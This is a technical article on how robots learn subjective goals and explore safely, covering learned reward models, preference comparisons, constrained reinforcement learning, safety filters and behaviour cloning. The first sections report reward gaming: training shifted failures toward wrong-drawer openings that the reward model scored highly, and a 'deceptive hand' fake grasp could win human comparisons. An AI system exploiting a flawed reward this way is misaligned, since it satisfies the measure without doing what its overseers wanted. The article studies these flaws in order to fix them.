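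Two common tests of a reward model would have missed this. Success rose during training, and in simulation Robometer scored a random success by the starting policy above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance. The overall figure hid this weakness because most other failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise. Opening the wrong drawer scored far higher than these failures, so training replaced many of them with wrong-drawer openings.

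Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by redrawing each simulated attempt with every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, so a robot that had opened the wrong drawer seemed to have moved nothing. *Robometer* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, had found in its own test with bowls that a rival model often gave full marks for handling the wrong object and that Robometer rarely did. Robometer had the same weakness with drawers.

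### Pass marks and the edge of a good fold

The simplest way to turn judgement into a reward is to write down criteria and have someone pass or fail each attempt, as RECAP's annotators did. This gives an ordinary sparse reward, which doesn't measure degrees of quality.

A pass mark also forces people to sort similar outcomes into successes and failures. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, had a person fold a towel into a triangle with a robot arm, which they steered using a virtual-reality headset and controller. The researchers used 150 attempts, half of which succeeded and half of which timed out, to train a network to estimate how close the towel was to being finished. The labels were noisy because people inspecting the towels sometimes labelled similar end states differently.

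"Folded into a triangle" is about as objective as a cloth goal can be, so the result suggests that even judging whether a cloth is "folded" is partly subjective. Wang and colleagues don't say how often the labels conflicted, or whether the conflicting labels came from one person or several. The conflicts may also do limited harm. If people pass six out of ten nearly identical folds, a classifier trained on enough of these labels will give such folds a success probability of about 0.6, which is reasonable for a borderline fold as long as the clear cases are labelled consistently.

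### Asking which of two attempts is better

Asking people to compare two attempts avoids having to set a pass mark. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when giving absolute scores.

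To turn these choices into a reward, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that a network predicts for two clips. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over the clips that people chose. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9P + 0.05$. This limits how much one careless answer can distort the reward, because the predicted probability of any answer is never below 5%.

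The robot trains on the current reward while people compare clips of its latest behaviour, and their answers keep updating the reward. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the results were poor. In the video game Pong, for example, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and OpenAI describes the backflip it produced as much less elegant. The researchers supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance themselves, so this is weak evidence that other people would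 prefer the learned backflip. It does show that a subjective goal doesn't always require demonstrations, because most people can say which of two backflips looks better even though they can't easily demonstrate one on one leg.

Comparisons can rank every fold without showing which ones are good enough, because the formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. A laundry would still need someone to decide what minimum reward makes a fold acceptable.

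Pooling answers from people with different tastes can also make the robot serve only the majority. If 60% of customers prefer towels folded in half and 40% prefer thirds, the model's reward for folding in half is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. A policy that maximises this reward folds every towel in half, so 40% of customers always get the wrong fold. The remedy is to record who gave each answer and learn a separate reward for each customer.

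People comparing video clips also can't judge qualities that the clips don't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint torques from their robot tasks because torque is not directly visible in a clip. A robot that handles glasses would need to measure force separately.

The same kind of comparison can evaluate a finished policy. RoboArena ranks robot policies by combining people's judgements of which of two attempts is better. The judges aren't told which policy produced which attempt. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey roughly 150 ways to score robot behaviour, including RoboArena. They conclude that human verdicts are the closest to what people want but are expensive and can be inconsistent, while cheaper scores tend to be less trustworthy.

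### Showing the standard

Recordings of someone folding twenty towels neatly show what that person means by neat, including details they would never think to list. This is the best argument for using demonstrations when a goal is subjective. But the recordings don't show which details are requirements and which are habits. If the label ends up inside every time, the person may care about it, or may just pick up towels that way.

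The demonstrator also has to be able to meet the standard with the robot. Wang and colleagues report that their operator was not adept at handling cloth by remote control, and spent most of one example attempt struggling to get a good grasp. Such an operator can probably recognise much neater folds than they can demonstrate. They can still ask for those folds through comparisons, provided the robot sometimes produces them.

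### Checking a written reward against someone's preferences

A designer can also write the reward by hand and use comparisons to check it. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward function's ranking of attempts agrees with a person's:

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_h)}}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $D$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $T_h$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. If there are 15 pairs with no ties, and the reward and the person rank 12 of them the same way, TAC is $(12-3)/15 = 0.6$. TAC ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for full agreement. Calculating it requires no training, so a designer can check a new set of weights immediately.

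In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), 11 people chose between ready-made rewards for the hungry and thirsty creature that Booth and colleagues used. With TAC, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that led to good policies, and 82% of them preferred having it.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Everyone saw 15 pairs of clips labelled with an expert's preferences, and the return their current weights gave each clip. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC score. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five. The group with TAC also reported a 30% lower mental workload,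 though they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

With groups this small, the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, one summary number may have helped, even though the other group could have worked out the agreement from the returns on the screen.

Muslimani and colleagues then used a program to learn the weights from 148 of the expert's comparisons, with a smooth version of TAC as the training objective. The resulting policies landed on the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the usual Bradley-Terry method, a difference that could be due to chance. Policies trained on the game's own hand-written reward landed 100% of the time, but landing on a pad is an objective goal, and people had already found a good formula for it.

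They also prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised version of their objective leads to the same reward with noisy labels as with clean ones. One condition is that each pair has less than a 50% chance of being labelled wrongly. The deceptive hand would probably violate this condition, because someone comparing a convincing fake grasp with a clumsy real one may well choose the fake more often than not.

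### Whether a checklist is enough

A sceptic could reply that a checklist makes most subjective goals objective. A neat towel might need corners within 1 cm of each other, parallel edges, no visible wrinkle longer than 3 cm and a stack no higher than 4 cm. People will apply these items more consistently than the word "neat", and a robot can measure some of them. The items can also be graded instead of pass or fail. Wan and colleagues describe rules that score the margin by which an attempt meets a condition, so corners 0.2 cm apart would score higher than corners 0.9 cm apart.

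This objection is partly right. A laundry can write such a list into its contract and from then on use it to judge whether a towel is acceptable, even if a customer complains. But the laundry has then replaced the original goal with a different, objective one.

If the customer's opinion still matters, the checklist is only a proxy for it, and a robot can satisfy the checklist without pleasing the customer. Muslimani and colleagues call driving preferences inherently subjective, but to teach cars an aggressive style in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they labelled 118 pairs of drives using measurable signs of aggression, such as collisions and leaving the track. The resulting cars hit opponents and left the track significantly more often than cars trained on the standard reward. They didn't attempt significantly more overtaking or finish in significantly better positions, so a spectator might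 call them clumsy rather than aggressive.

A short checklist, despite its gaps, is probably enough for sorting the attempts of a robot that copies people, because most of its folds will resemble human ones and few will be strange enough to pass when they shouldn't. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to find those strange folds, so someone has to keep inspecting the folds with the highest scores, as Singh and colleagues did with their image classifier. If a towel passes every item and the inspector still wants to refold it, the list needs another item.

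## Safety constraints and the risk of exploring on a real robot

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try bad actions to find out that they are bad. Some of the results are easy to fix, like a badly folded towel, but a broken plate or a crushed finger cannot be undone.

### What exploration damages

Adding independent random noise to each action for exploration can make a robot's motion jerky and damage its motors and gearboxes, according to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), which draws on several real-robot projects. Falls and collisions cause further damage.

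*ROBEL* (Ahn, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 29 motors broke while its low-cost robots, a three-fingered hand and a four-legged walker, trained for about 14,000 hours at two sites. That is roughly one motor every 480 hours. It is unclear how much of the breakage came from exploring, because the count includes failures while the robots were still under development and there is no comparison with robots repeating a fixed motion.

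Training also wears parts down without breaking them. *How to Train Your Robot* reports that in one project, wear on a gripper's fingers cut a grasping policy's performance by 5% after as few as 800 grasps.

Damage to objects costs money and also interrupts training. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk and put the carton back before the robot can practise again.

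The damage and interruptions that come with exploring are tolerable when the robot is cheap and sturdy. In *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a small four-legged robot for about $2,200, with 3D-printed parts that are easy to replace. It learned to walk from its own physical experience in about an hour. People sometimes had to stop it and untangle its cables, and a leg broke during one experiment, but they repaired it within ten minutes. The robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) fell 38 times with only two minor hardware failures, caused by loose screws and glue, and after most falls it was running again within five seconds. Exploring is riskier for a robot arm that handles glasses or works next to people, because it could break the glasses or hurt someone.

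### Three demands for safety

People who ask for a safe robot may want different things. A household needs the finished policy to be safe, but may not care how much the robot broke while learning it. A laboratory with one expensive arm also needs to limit the average damage during training. If a person is within reach of the robot, every attempt, including the first, must avoid serious harm.

A method can meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, a robot could break hundreds of plates while learning and then never break one in a kitchen.

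### A penalty and a limit

Suppose a robot has to clear a table, and training can produce two policies. The fast policy succeeds in 95% of attempts and breaks a plate in 2%. The careful policy succeeds in 85% and breaks a plate in 0.1%. If a success earns 1 and a broken plate costs $\lambda$, their average scores are

$$\text{fast: } 0.95 - 0.02\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } 0.85 - 0.001\lambda$$

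The scores are equal when $\lambda = 0.10/0.019 \approx 5.3$. The fast policy scores higher below this penalty, and the careful policy scores higher above it. When the penalty exceeds 850, leaving the table alone is best, because even the careful policy's average score is negative.

The designer therefore also has to choose the penalty, which sets how many successes offset one broken plate, before knowing which policies the robot will find or how often they will break things. The other terms of a reward can also outweigh a penalty, as they did for the simulated robot that pressed a patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force and still scored well.

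A 0.5% limit on breakage rules out the fast policy and permits the careful one, however much a success is worth. Somebody still has to choose the limit, but a restaurant owner would probably find it easier to say how many plates per thousand they are willing to lose than how many cleared tables one plate is worth. Roy also proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour than engineering a reward.

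### How constrained reinforcement learning works

The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a second score, the cost, to the ordinary reward, and limits its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected cost. Suppose breaking a plate has a cost of 1 and ends the attempt, and everything else has a cost of 0. Then $J_C$ is the probability that an attempt breaks a plate, and a limit of 0.5% means $d = 0.005$.

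Many algorithms solve this problem through its Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the policy with the current $\lambda$ and updating the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. If the robot breaks plates in 2% of attempts, $J_C - d$ is 0.015 and the weight rises, while at 0.1% the weight falls. The algorithm searches for the weight so that the designer doesn't have to guess it.

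With only the two table-clearing policies, $\lambda$ eventually hovers around 5.3, and the robot switches between them. The best solution uses the fast policy in 21% of attempts and the careful one in the rest, which gives a success rate of 87.1% and breaks exactly 0.5% of plates. A limit on average breakage allows the robot to use the fast policy occasionally, so a designer who wants every attempt to be careful has to write a stricter constraint.

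According to *How to Train Your Robot*, penalties are hard to use because they need careful tuning, and constraints usually work better. While the robot stays within a constraint, the constraint has no effect on training, so it can't interfere with the reward. In one walking project, constraints limited how far the robot's body could tilt. However, constraints that are too strict make the robot explore too little and learn slowly.

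### Why the limit does not protect training

Constrained training is meant to produce a final policy that stays within the limit, but the policies along the way may exceed it. If the robot needs 10,000 attempts to learn and breaks a plate in 2% of them, it breaks 200 plates. Even if it kept to the 0.5% limit from the first attempt, it would still break 50.

The penalty also rises only after plates have broken, because the algorithm estimates the breakage rate from the robot's own attempts. This estimate is poor when breakages are rare. If the robot breaks a plate in 0.1% of attempts on average, about nine in ten batches of 100 attempts will have no breakages.

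Checking the finished policy takes many attempts too. To show with 95% confidence that its breakage rate is below 0.5%, the robot has to make about 600 attempts without breaking anything. The careful policy would pass this test only 55% of the time, even though its breakage rate is well below 0.5%.

*Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that a robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Protecting a real robot therefore means letting it have accidents in simulation, restricting its actions in advance, or giving it information about failures from another source.

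### Practising in simulation

A simulator removes the danger only until the policy moves to a real robot, which may behave differently.

Lupu and colleagues tested how well scores in simulation predict performance on a real robot. They trained 2,304 walking policies in simulation, chose ten with a wide range of scores, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. The test measured speed rather than damage, and the researchers had not varied the simulator's physics during training, which is a common way to make policies more robust. Still, if a simulator can't reliably rank policies by speed, its ranking by damage needs checking too.

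Varying the simulated physics during training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *How to Train Your Robot* reports that robots trained this way occasionally misbehaved on real hardware even after passing every safety check in simulation. Simple rules, such as limits on torque and acceleration, then shut the robots down.

A learned world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, can replace a hand-built simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) trained a vision-language-action model inside such a network, scoring success and safety separately. In tests on five real tasks, a robot arm controlled by the trained model completed the task in 76% of trials and did so safely in 70%. It therefore broke a safety rule in about one of every 13 successes. These figures are rough because there were few trials.

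### Limits on force and speed

Fixed limits start protecting the robot on its first attempt because they don't depend on what it has learned. A robot picking objects out of a bin can reject any action that would take its gripper outside the space above the bin. It can also cap its speed and stop when a wrist force sensor detects an impact. *How to Train Your Robot* describes this combination as workable for slow tasks such as grasping.

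A hard stop at the edge of the permitted space can be too late for a fast arm. A control barrier function makes the robot slow down as it gets closer. The designer chooses a quantity $h$ that is positive while the robot is safe, such as its distance from a wall, and requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. If $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a gripper 10 cm from the wall may approach at up to 20 cm per second, and at 1 cm the maximum is 2 cm per second. At every step, a small calculation finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy chose.

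*Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) applies this idea to joint accelerations. In experiments on a seven-joint arm and a 19-joint humanoid, the method led to far fewer constraint violations with no measurable loss of normal performance. However, the experiments tested deployed policies, so they are weaker evidence about exploration, when a policy pushes against its limits more often.

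These methods work only against hazards the designer can describe with a formula. A limit on force, for example, doesn't stop a robot from gently tilting a full jug over a laptop.

For people, the traditional protection is distance. A factory robot works in a cell that keeps employees away from it, and according to ANSI, the American standards institute, sensors can stop the robot when someone enters. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the current international standard for such cells, and it also covers robots that share their space with workers. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, lists three ways of sharing that the standard recognises:

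- a worker guides the robot by hand
- the robot monitors its speed and its distance from people
- the robot's power and force stay low enough for contact to be acceptable

*More safety for humans and machines*, by the industrial sensor maker SICK, explains that the standard now includes biomechanical limits on the force and pressure of a collision with a person. These limits used to be in a separate ISO specification, *Robotics — Collaborative robots*, which covered transient contact, such as a brief knock, and quasi-static contact, in which the robot traps part of the body.

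These rules don't cover a robot that folds laundry at home. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products and places open to the public. The designer of a home robot can still use the limits, and according to ISO (2016), the principles in that specification can be useful outside industry, but following them doesn't show that the robot is safe at home.

### Filters that learn what a failure looks like

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a safety filter for failures that have no simple formula. In one task, a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. If it yanks up the bottom of the bag, a spill may be unavoidable before any sweets fall out, so a program that recognises spills would react too late.

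Their filter uses a world model to look ahead. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a margin $\ell(z)$ that is positive in safe states and negative in failed ones. Here $z$ is the world model's compressed description of the scene. The filter then estimates

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Big\}$$

where $z'$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is the lowest margin that the robot will reach even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Just after the yank, the margin might still be 0.3, but if every possible future includes a margin of −0.2 or worse, $V$ is −0.2. The filter leaves the policy alone while $V$ is positive and takes over when failure is about to become unavoidable.

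The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. On the real arm, it also corrected a person steering the robot by remote control, and it worked with bags of a colour not in its training data.

The filter's reliability depends on its data, which included random exploration and unsafe demonstrations. If that data includes no torn bags, the world model may predict that a lift is safe when it will cause a spill. In *AnySafe* (2025), the world model for a real arm that sweeps small objects across a table learned from 300 recordings of remote control and 1,000 of random movements. Random movements with a brush do little harm, but near a shelf of glasses they would cause the accidents that the filter is supposed to prevent.

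### Recovery policies on real robots

Thananjeyan and colleagues train two policies. A task policy pursues the reward, and a recovery policy takes over when the task policy is about to cause harm. A network called a safety critic decides when to switch. It estimates

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

where $c$ is 1 if the robot is violating a constraint and 0 otherwise. This is like the relation for Q, except that it predicts harm instead of reward. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9, an action that makes a collision certain in three steps has a risk of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. When the risk of the task policy's chosen action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

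Before training starts, the critic learns from examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced most of these by deliberately steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task with blocks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, and performance dropped significantly with fewer.

They also tested the method on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which is expensive and has delicate arms. The robot had to bring its tool within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. The method's ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next-best method. The comparison included a Lagrangian method, so it is direct evidence that overriding actions can protect a real robot better than adjusting a penalty, though each method had only three runs.

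The recovery policy has to stay on after training. Because it always overrode dangerous actions during training, the task policy may keep choosing them when it runs alone.

*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combined a recovery policy with a world model that predicts only a few steps ahead. A real robot arm had to push a fragile object without hitting a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and play a simple form of soccer without losing the ball. During training, failures that needed a person's help fell by 73.1%, and task performance rose by 11.3% on average.

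Most of these methods rely on the critic even in unfamiliar situations. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a critic that also estimates how much evidence supports its prediction. The recovery policy takes over if the predicted risk is high or the evidence is limited. They tested it on a real arm that had to plug a USB connector into a slot without pressing too hard or touching protected parts of the motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours, and the table gives the averages.

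| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a standard system for real robots | 56 | 71% |
| Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another standard algorithm | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an older critic | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI, using predicted risk only | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The penalty reduced unsafe events by about a quarter. The new critic was hardly better than the older one when it used predicted risk alone, so most of SEVI's advantage came from stepping in when the critic was uncertain. SEVI also had the highest success rate, perhaps because the robot spent less of its limited time in situations where it could learn little.

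Fifteen unsafe events per session is still one every 12 minutes. That rate may be acceptable to a laboratory that wants to limit average damage, but not to someone standing next to the arm. The critic also detected only 57% of unsafe attempts when the researchers added unfamiliar objects or rearranged the cables, compared with 82% under familiar conditions.

Setting the thresholds for this protection took 50 failed attempts, whereas the full method avoided 41 unsafe events in an average session compared with SERL. The failed attempts were still worthwhile over several sessions, and a person can stage failures more gently than an exploring robot would cause them.

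### Staying close to a demonstrated policy

A robot can also start from a policy that copies a person and change it slowly. Li and colleagues train their task policy this way. They compare the new policy $\pi$ with the previous one $\pi_k$ through the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_k(a\mid s)}$$

which shows how much more likely the new policy is to choose action $a$. The training objective stops rewarding changes that push the ratio beyond $1-\epsilon$ or $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, there is no gain in making a good action more than 20% more likely in one round.

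This prevents sudden changes, but the robot can still drift away from the demonstrations over many rounds. If an action's probability rises by 20% each round, after ten rounds the action is $1.2^{10} \approx 6$ times as likely as it was at the start. A stronger version compares every new policy with the original demonstrations, but this also limits how far the robot can improve on them.

Even a small change in the policy can break a plate. If the robot releases the plate 2 cm from the usual place, it is unharmed in the middle of a table but falls and breaks at the edge. Keeping policy changes small is still a sensible way to reduce accidents, but it doesn't replace a safety filter or a force limit.

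### What skilled demonstrations leave out

There is evidence that trial and error can break things, but how much this matters depends on the task. It is a fairly minor concern for folding towels, because a towel survives being dropped and a force limit protects the arm from most collisions with the table. It is much more serious when the robot handles glass or would be very expensive to repair.

Demonstrations reduce the danger because a person who can already carry plates makes the early attempts, when a beginner would break the most. With behaviour cloning, the risk returns only when the copied policy first runs on its own and may drift into states the demonstrations didn't cover.

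Skilled people rarely fail, so recordings of their demonstrations contain little information about what to avoid. If a person always keeps the robot's arm 10 cm from a shelf, the robot can't learn from the recordings whether 9 cm is dangerous or even 1 cm is safe. It also can't learn what to do with a cracked plate if every plate in the recordings was sound.

In the USB experiment, SERL had an unsafe event about every three minutes, even though it learns from successful demonstrations as well as from practice. Copying a person more closely might have prevented some of these events, but the successful demonstrations alone weren't enough to teach the robot to explore safely.

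The recent safety methods fill this gap with other kinds of recordings. Li and colleagues collected demonstrations of the task, of failures, and of recoveries from near-failures. Shithil and Liu used 50 demonstrations of plugging in the connector and 200 of recovering from trouble.

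## Copying the demonstrated actions

Safety methods that learn from recorded failures need those recordings because the robot still explores. Behaviour cloning trains a policy without any exploration. It is a form of supervised learning, the method that also trains a network to name the animal in a photograph from thousands of labelled examples. Here each recorded observation $s_i$ is an example, and the person's action $a_i$ is its label. For actions that are continuous numbers, such as a gripper's velocity, a common loss is the average squared error over the $N$ recorded steps:

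$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Squared error works badly when people do the task in more than one way. If half of them lift a shirt by the shoulders and half by the hem, the loss is lowest for a grasp between the two, which nobody used. A policy can instead assign a probability to every action and be trained to minimise the log loss, the average of $-\log \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$. It can then give the shoulders and the hem a 50% chance each.

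Neither loss contains a reward, so a sparse or badly written one can't harm training. The demonstrator sets the standard of quality. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training this way is much more stable than reinforcement learning because it involves no exploration.

### When one error leads to another

If a copied policy has a 0.1% chance of choosing a wrong action at each step, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. At 30 actions a second, 1,000 steps take about 33 seconds, so about 63% of attempts of that length contain at least one error. After an error, the towel may be in a state that no demonstration covered, where the policy chooses wrong actions far more often than 0.1% of the time.

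Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let an attempt last $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the chance that the copy disagrees with the person at step $t$, measured in the states that the person reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these chances. Until its first error, the copy does exactly what the person would do and sees the same states, so the chance that the first error comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1, and there are $T-t+1$ of them. Therefore

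$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

Doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound on the damage from errors. With one error in 100,000 steps, for example, the bound is 10 for a task of 1,000 steps and 40 for a task of 2,000.

The bound assumes that an action either matches the person's or doesn't, and that the robot never recovers from an error. This is accurate for tasks where a single error ruins everything that follows, but it is probably too pessimistic for folding, since a robot that grasps a towel 1 cm from the usual place can often carry on.

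### Asking the person again

More demonstrations of the same kind don't necessarily help, because a skilled person seldom gets into the states where the copy needs advice. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on a person's demonstrations.
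2. Let the policy control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

The policy now learns from the states that its own errors lead to. To see what this gains, let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the person takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the copy works for $t$ steps and the person finishes the job. Letting the copy work for one more step adds at most $u$, and only if the copy errs on that step. Adding up all $T$ steps gives

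$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u\,T\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches. If a person can undo any error within ten steps, $u$ is at most 10. With one error in 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.1 for 1,000 steps and 0.2 for 2,000.

This linear bound also has conditions. If an error is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. One network also has to fit the person's answers in both tidy and messy states. The proof that DAgger finds such a policy relies on a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks generally lack. It also requires many rounds of questions when $T$ is large.

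Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. The kart trained by behaviour cloning kept falling off, and extra laps by the human driver didn't help because they were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck right up against obstacles, where the program had never been. The player trained with DAgger eventually got free because its training data had grown to include that situation.

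On a real robot, DAgger brings back some of the danger that behaviour cloning avoids, because a partly trained policy has to control the robot and make mistakes while a person watches.

### Whether longer tasks are harder to copy

Ross and Bagnell's bound keeps the error rate $\epsilon$ fixed as the task gets longer. But a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. Foster and colleagues took this into account and showed that, with the log loss, the copy's shortfall in expected return is at most

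$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Here $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner chooses from. The length of the task doesn't appear. If only the final success counts, $R$ is 1 and a long task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn 1, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly.

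The proof considers whole attempts instead of single steps. A copy loses reward only if it deviates from the person during an attempt, and then it loses at most $R$. With the log loss, the chance of any deviation during an attempt depends on the number of demonstrations, not their length.

This holds only if the network can represent the demonstrator's policy, uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all robot policies do, and learns from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state. If the demonstrator's actions vary, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. When all three conditions hold, DAgger has no general advantage over behaviour cloning. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. However, the demonstrators were trained policies, which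 are more consistent than people folding shirts.

A bound based on the chance that the copy deviates from the person is useless when actions are continuous. If the person moves the gripper at 10 cm per second and the copy moves it at 10.01, the copy has deviated. A network will be slightly off at nearly every step, however many demonstrations it learns from, so some deviation is practically certain.

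Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that such tiny deviations can grow exponentially. A simplified version of their argument uses one number, the robot's distance $x$ from its intended path:

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\, x_t + u_t$$

Here $\rho$ is slightly more than 1 and $u_t$ is the robot's correction. The person knows whether the sign is plus or minus and never leaves the path, so the demonstrations only show $x = 0$ and don't reveal the sign. Suppose the copy corrects in proportion to the distance, $u = kx$. Each step then multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. Whatever $k$ is, at least one of these is $\rho$ or more in size, so the copy is unstable for at least one of the two signs. If $\rho$ is 1.05, a deviation of 1 mm then grows to at least 13 cm after 100 steps.

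This simplified system drifts even without corrections. The full proof uses systems that would settle if the robot did nothing, but the copy's own corrections make them unstable. The proof covers every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including reward learning without further practice, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state and has no randomness beyond a fixed amount of noise. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, the copy strayed further from the path as training went on, even though its prediction error fell. Random actions did better than any learned policy.

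These systems were designed to be difficult. Foster and colleagues' walker also had continuous actions, and its shortfall stayed flat. Exponential growth is therefore possible even with good prediction on the demonstrations, but there is little evidence that it is typical.

### Predicting several actions at once

In practice, many robots avoid much of this growth by predicting actions in chunks. The network predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before using a new prediction. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues developed the method for a two-armed robot that cost less than $20,000 and did precise jobs such as slotting in a battery (*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, 2023).

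Predicting actions in chunks reduces the number of decisions a robot makes. With 30 actions per chunk, a task of 1,000 steps takes 34 decisions. If each decision had a 0.1% chance of error, about 97% of attempts would be free of errors. This estimate is optimistic, because a chunk of 30 actions is harder to predict than one action.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason why chunking helps. Small deviations grow when the policy keeps reacting to them wrongly. During a chunk the policy doesn't react, so if the system is stable by itself, the deviations fade. A deviation that shrinks by 5% per step falls to about a fifth of its size over 30 steps. Robot arms are often stable in this way, because a low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the position the policy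 set. But if a robot is folding cloth and its gripper misses the corner, the mistake won't fade. A long chunk then does harm, because the robot keeps folding with an empty gripper.

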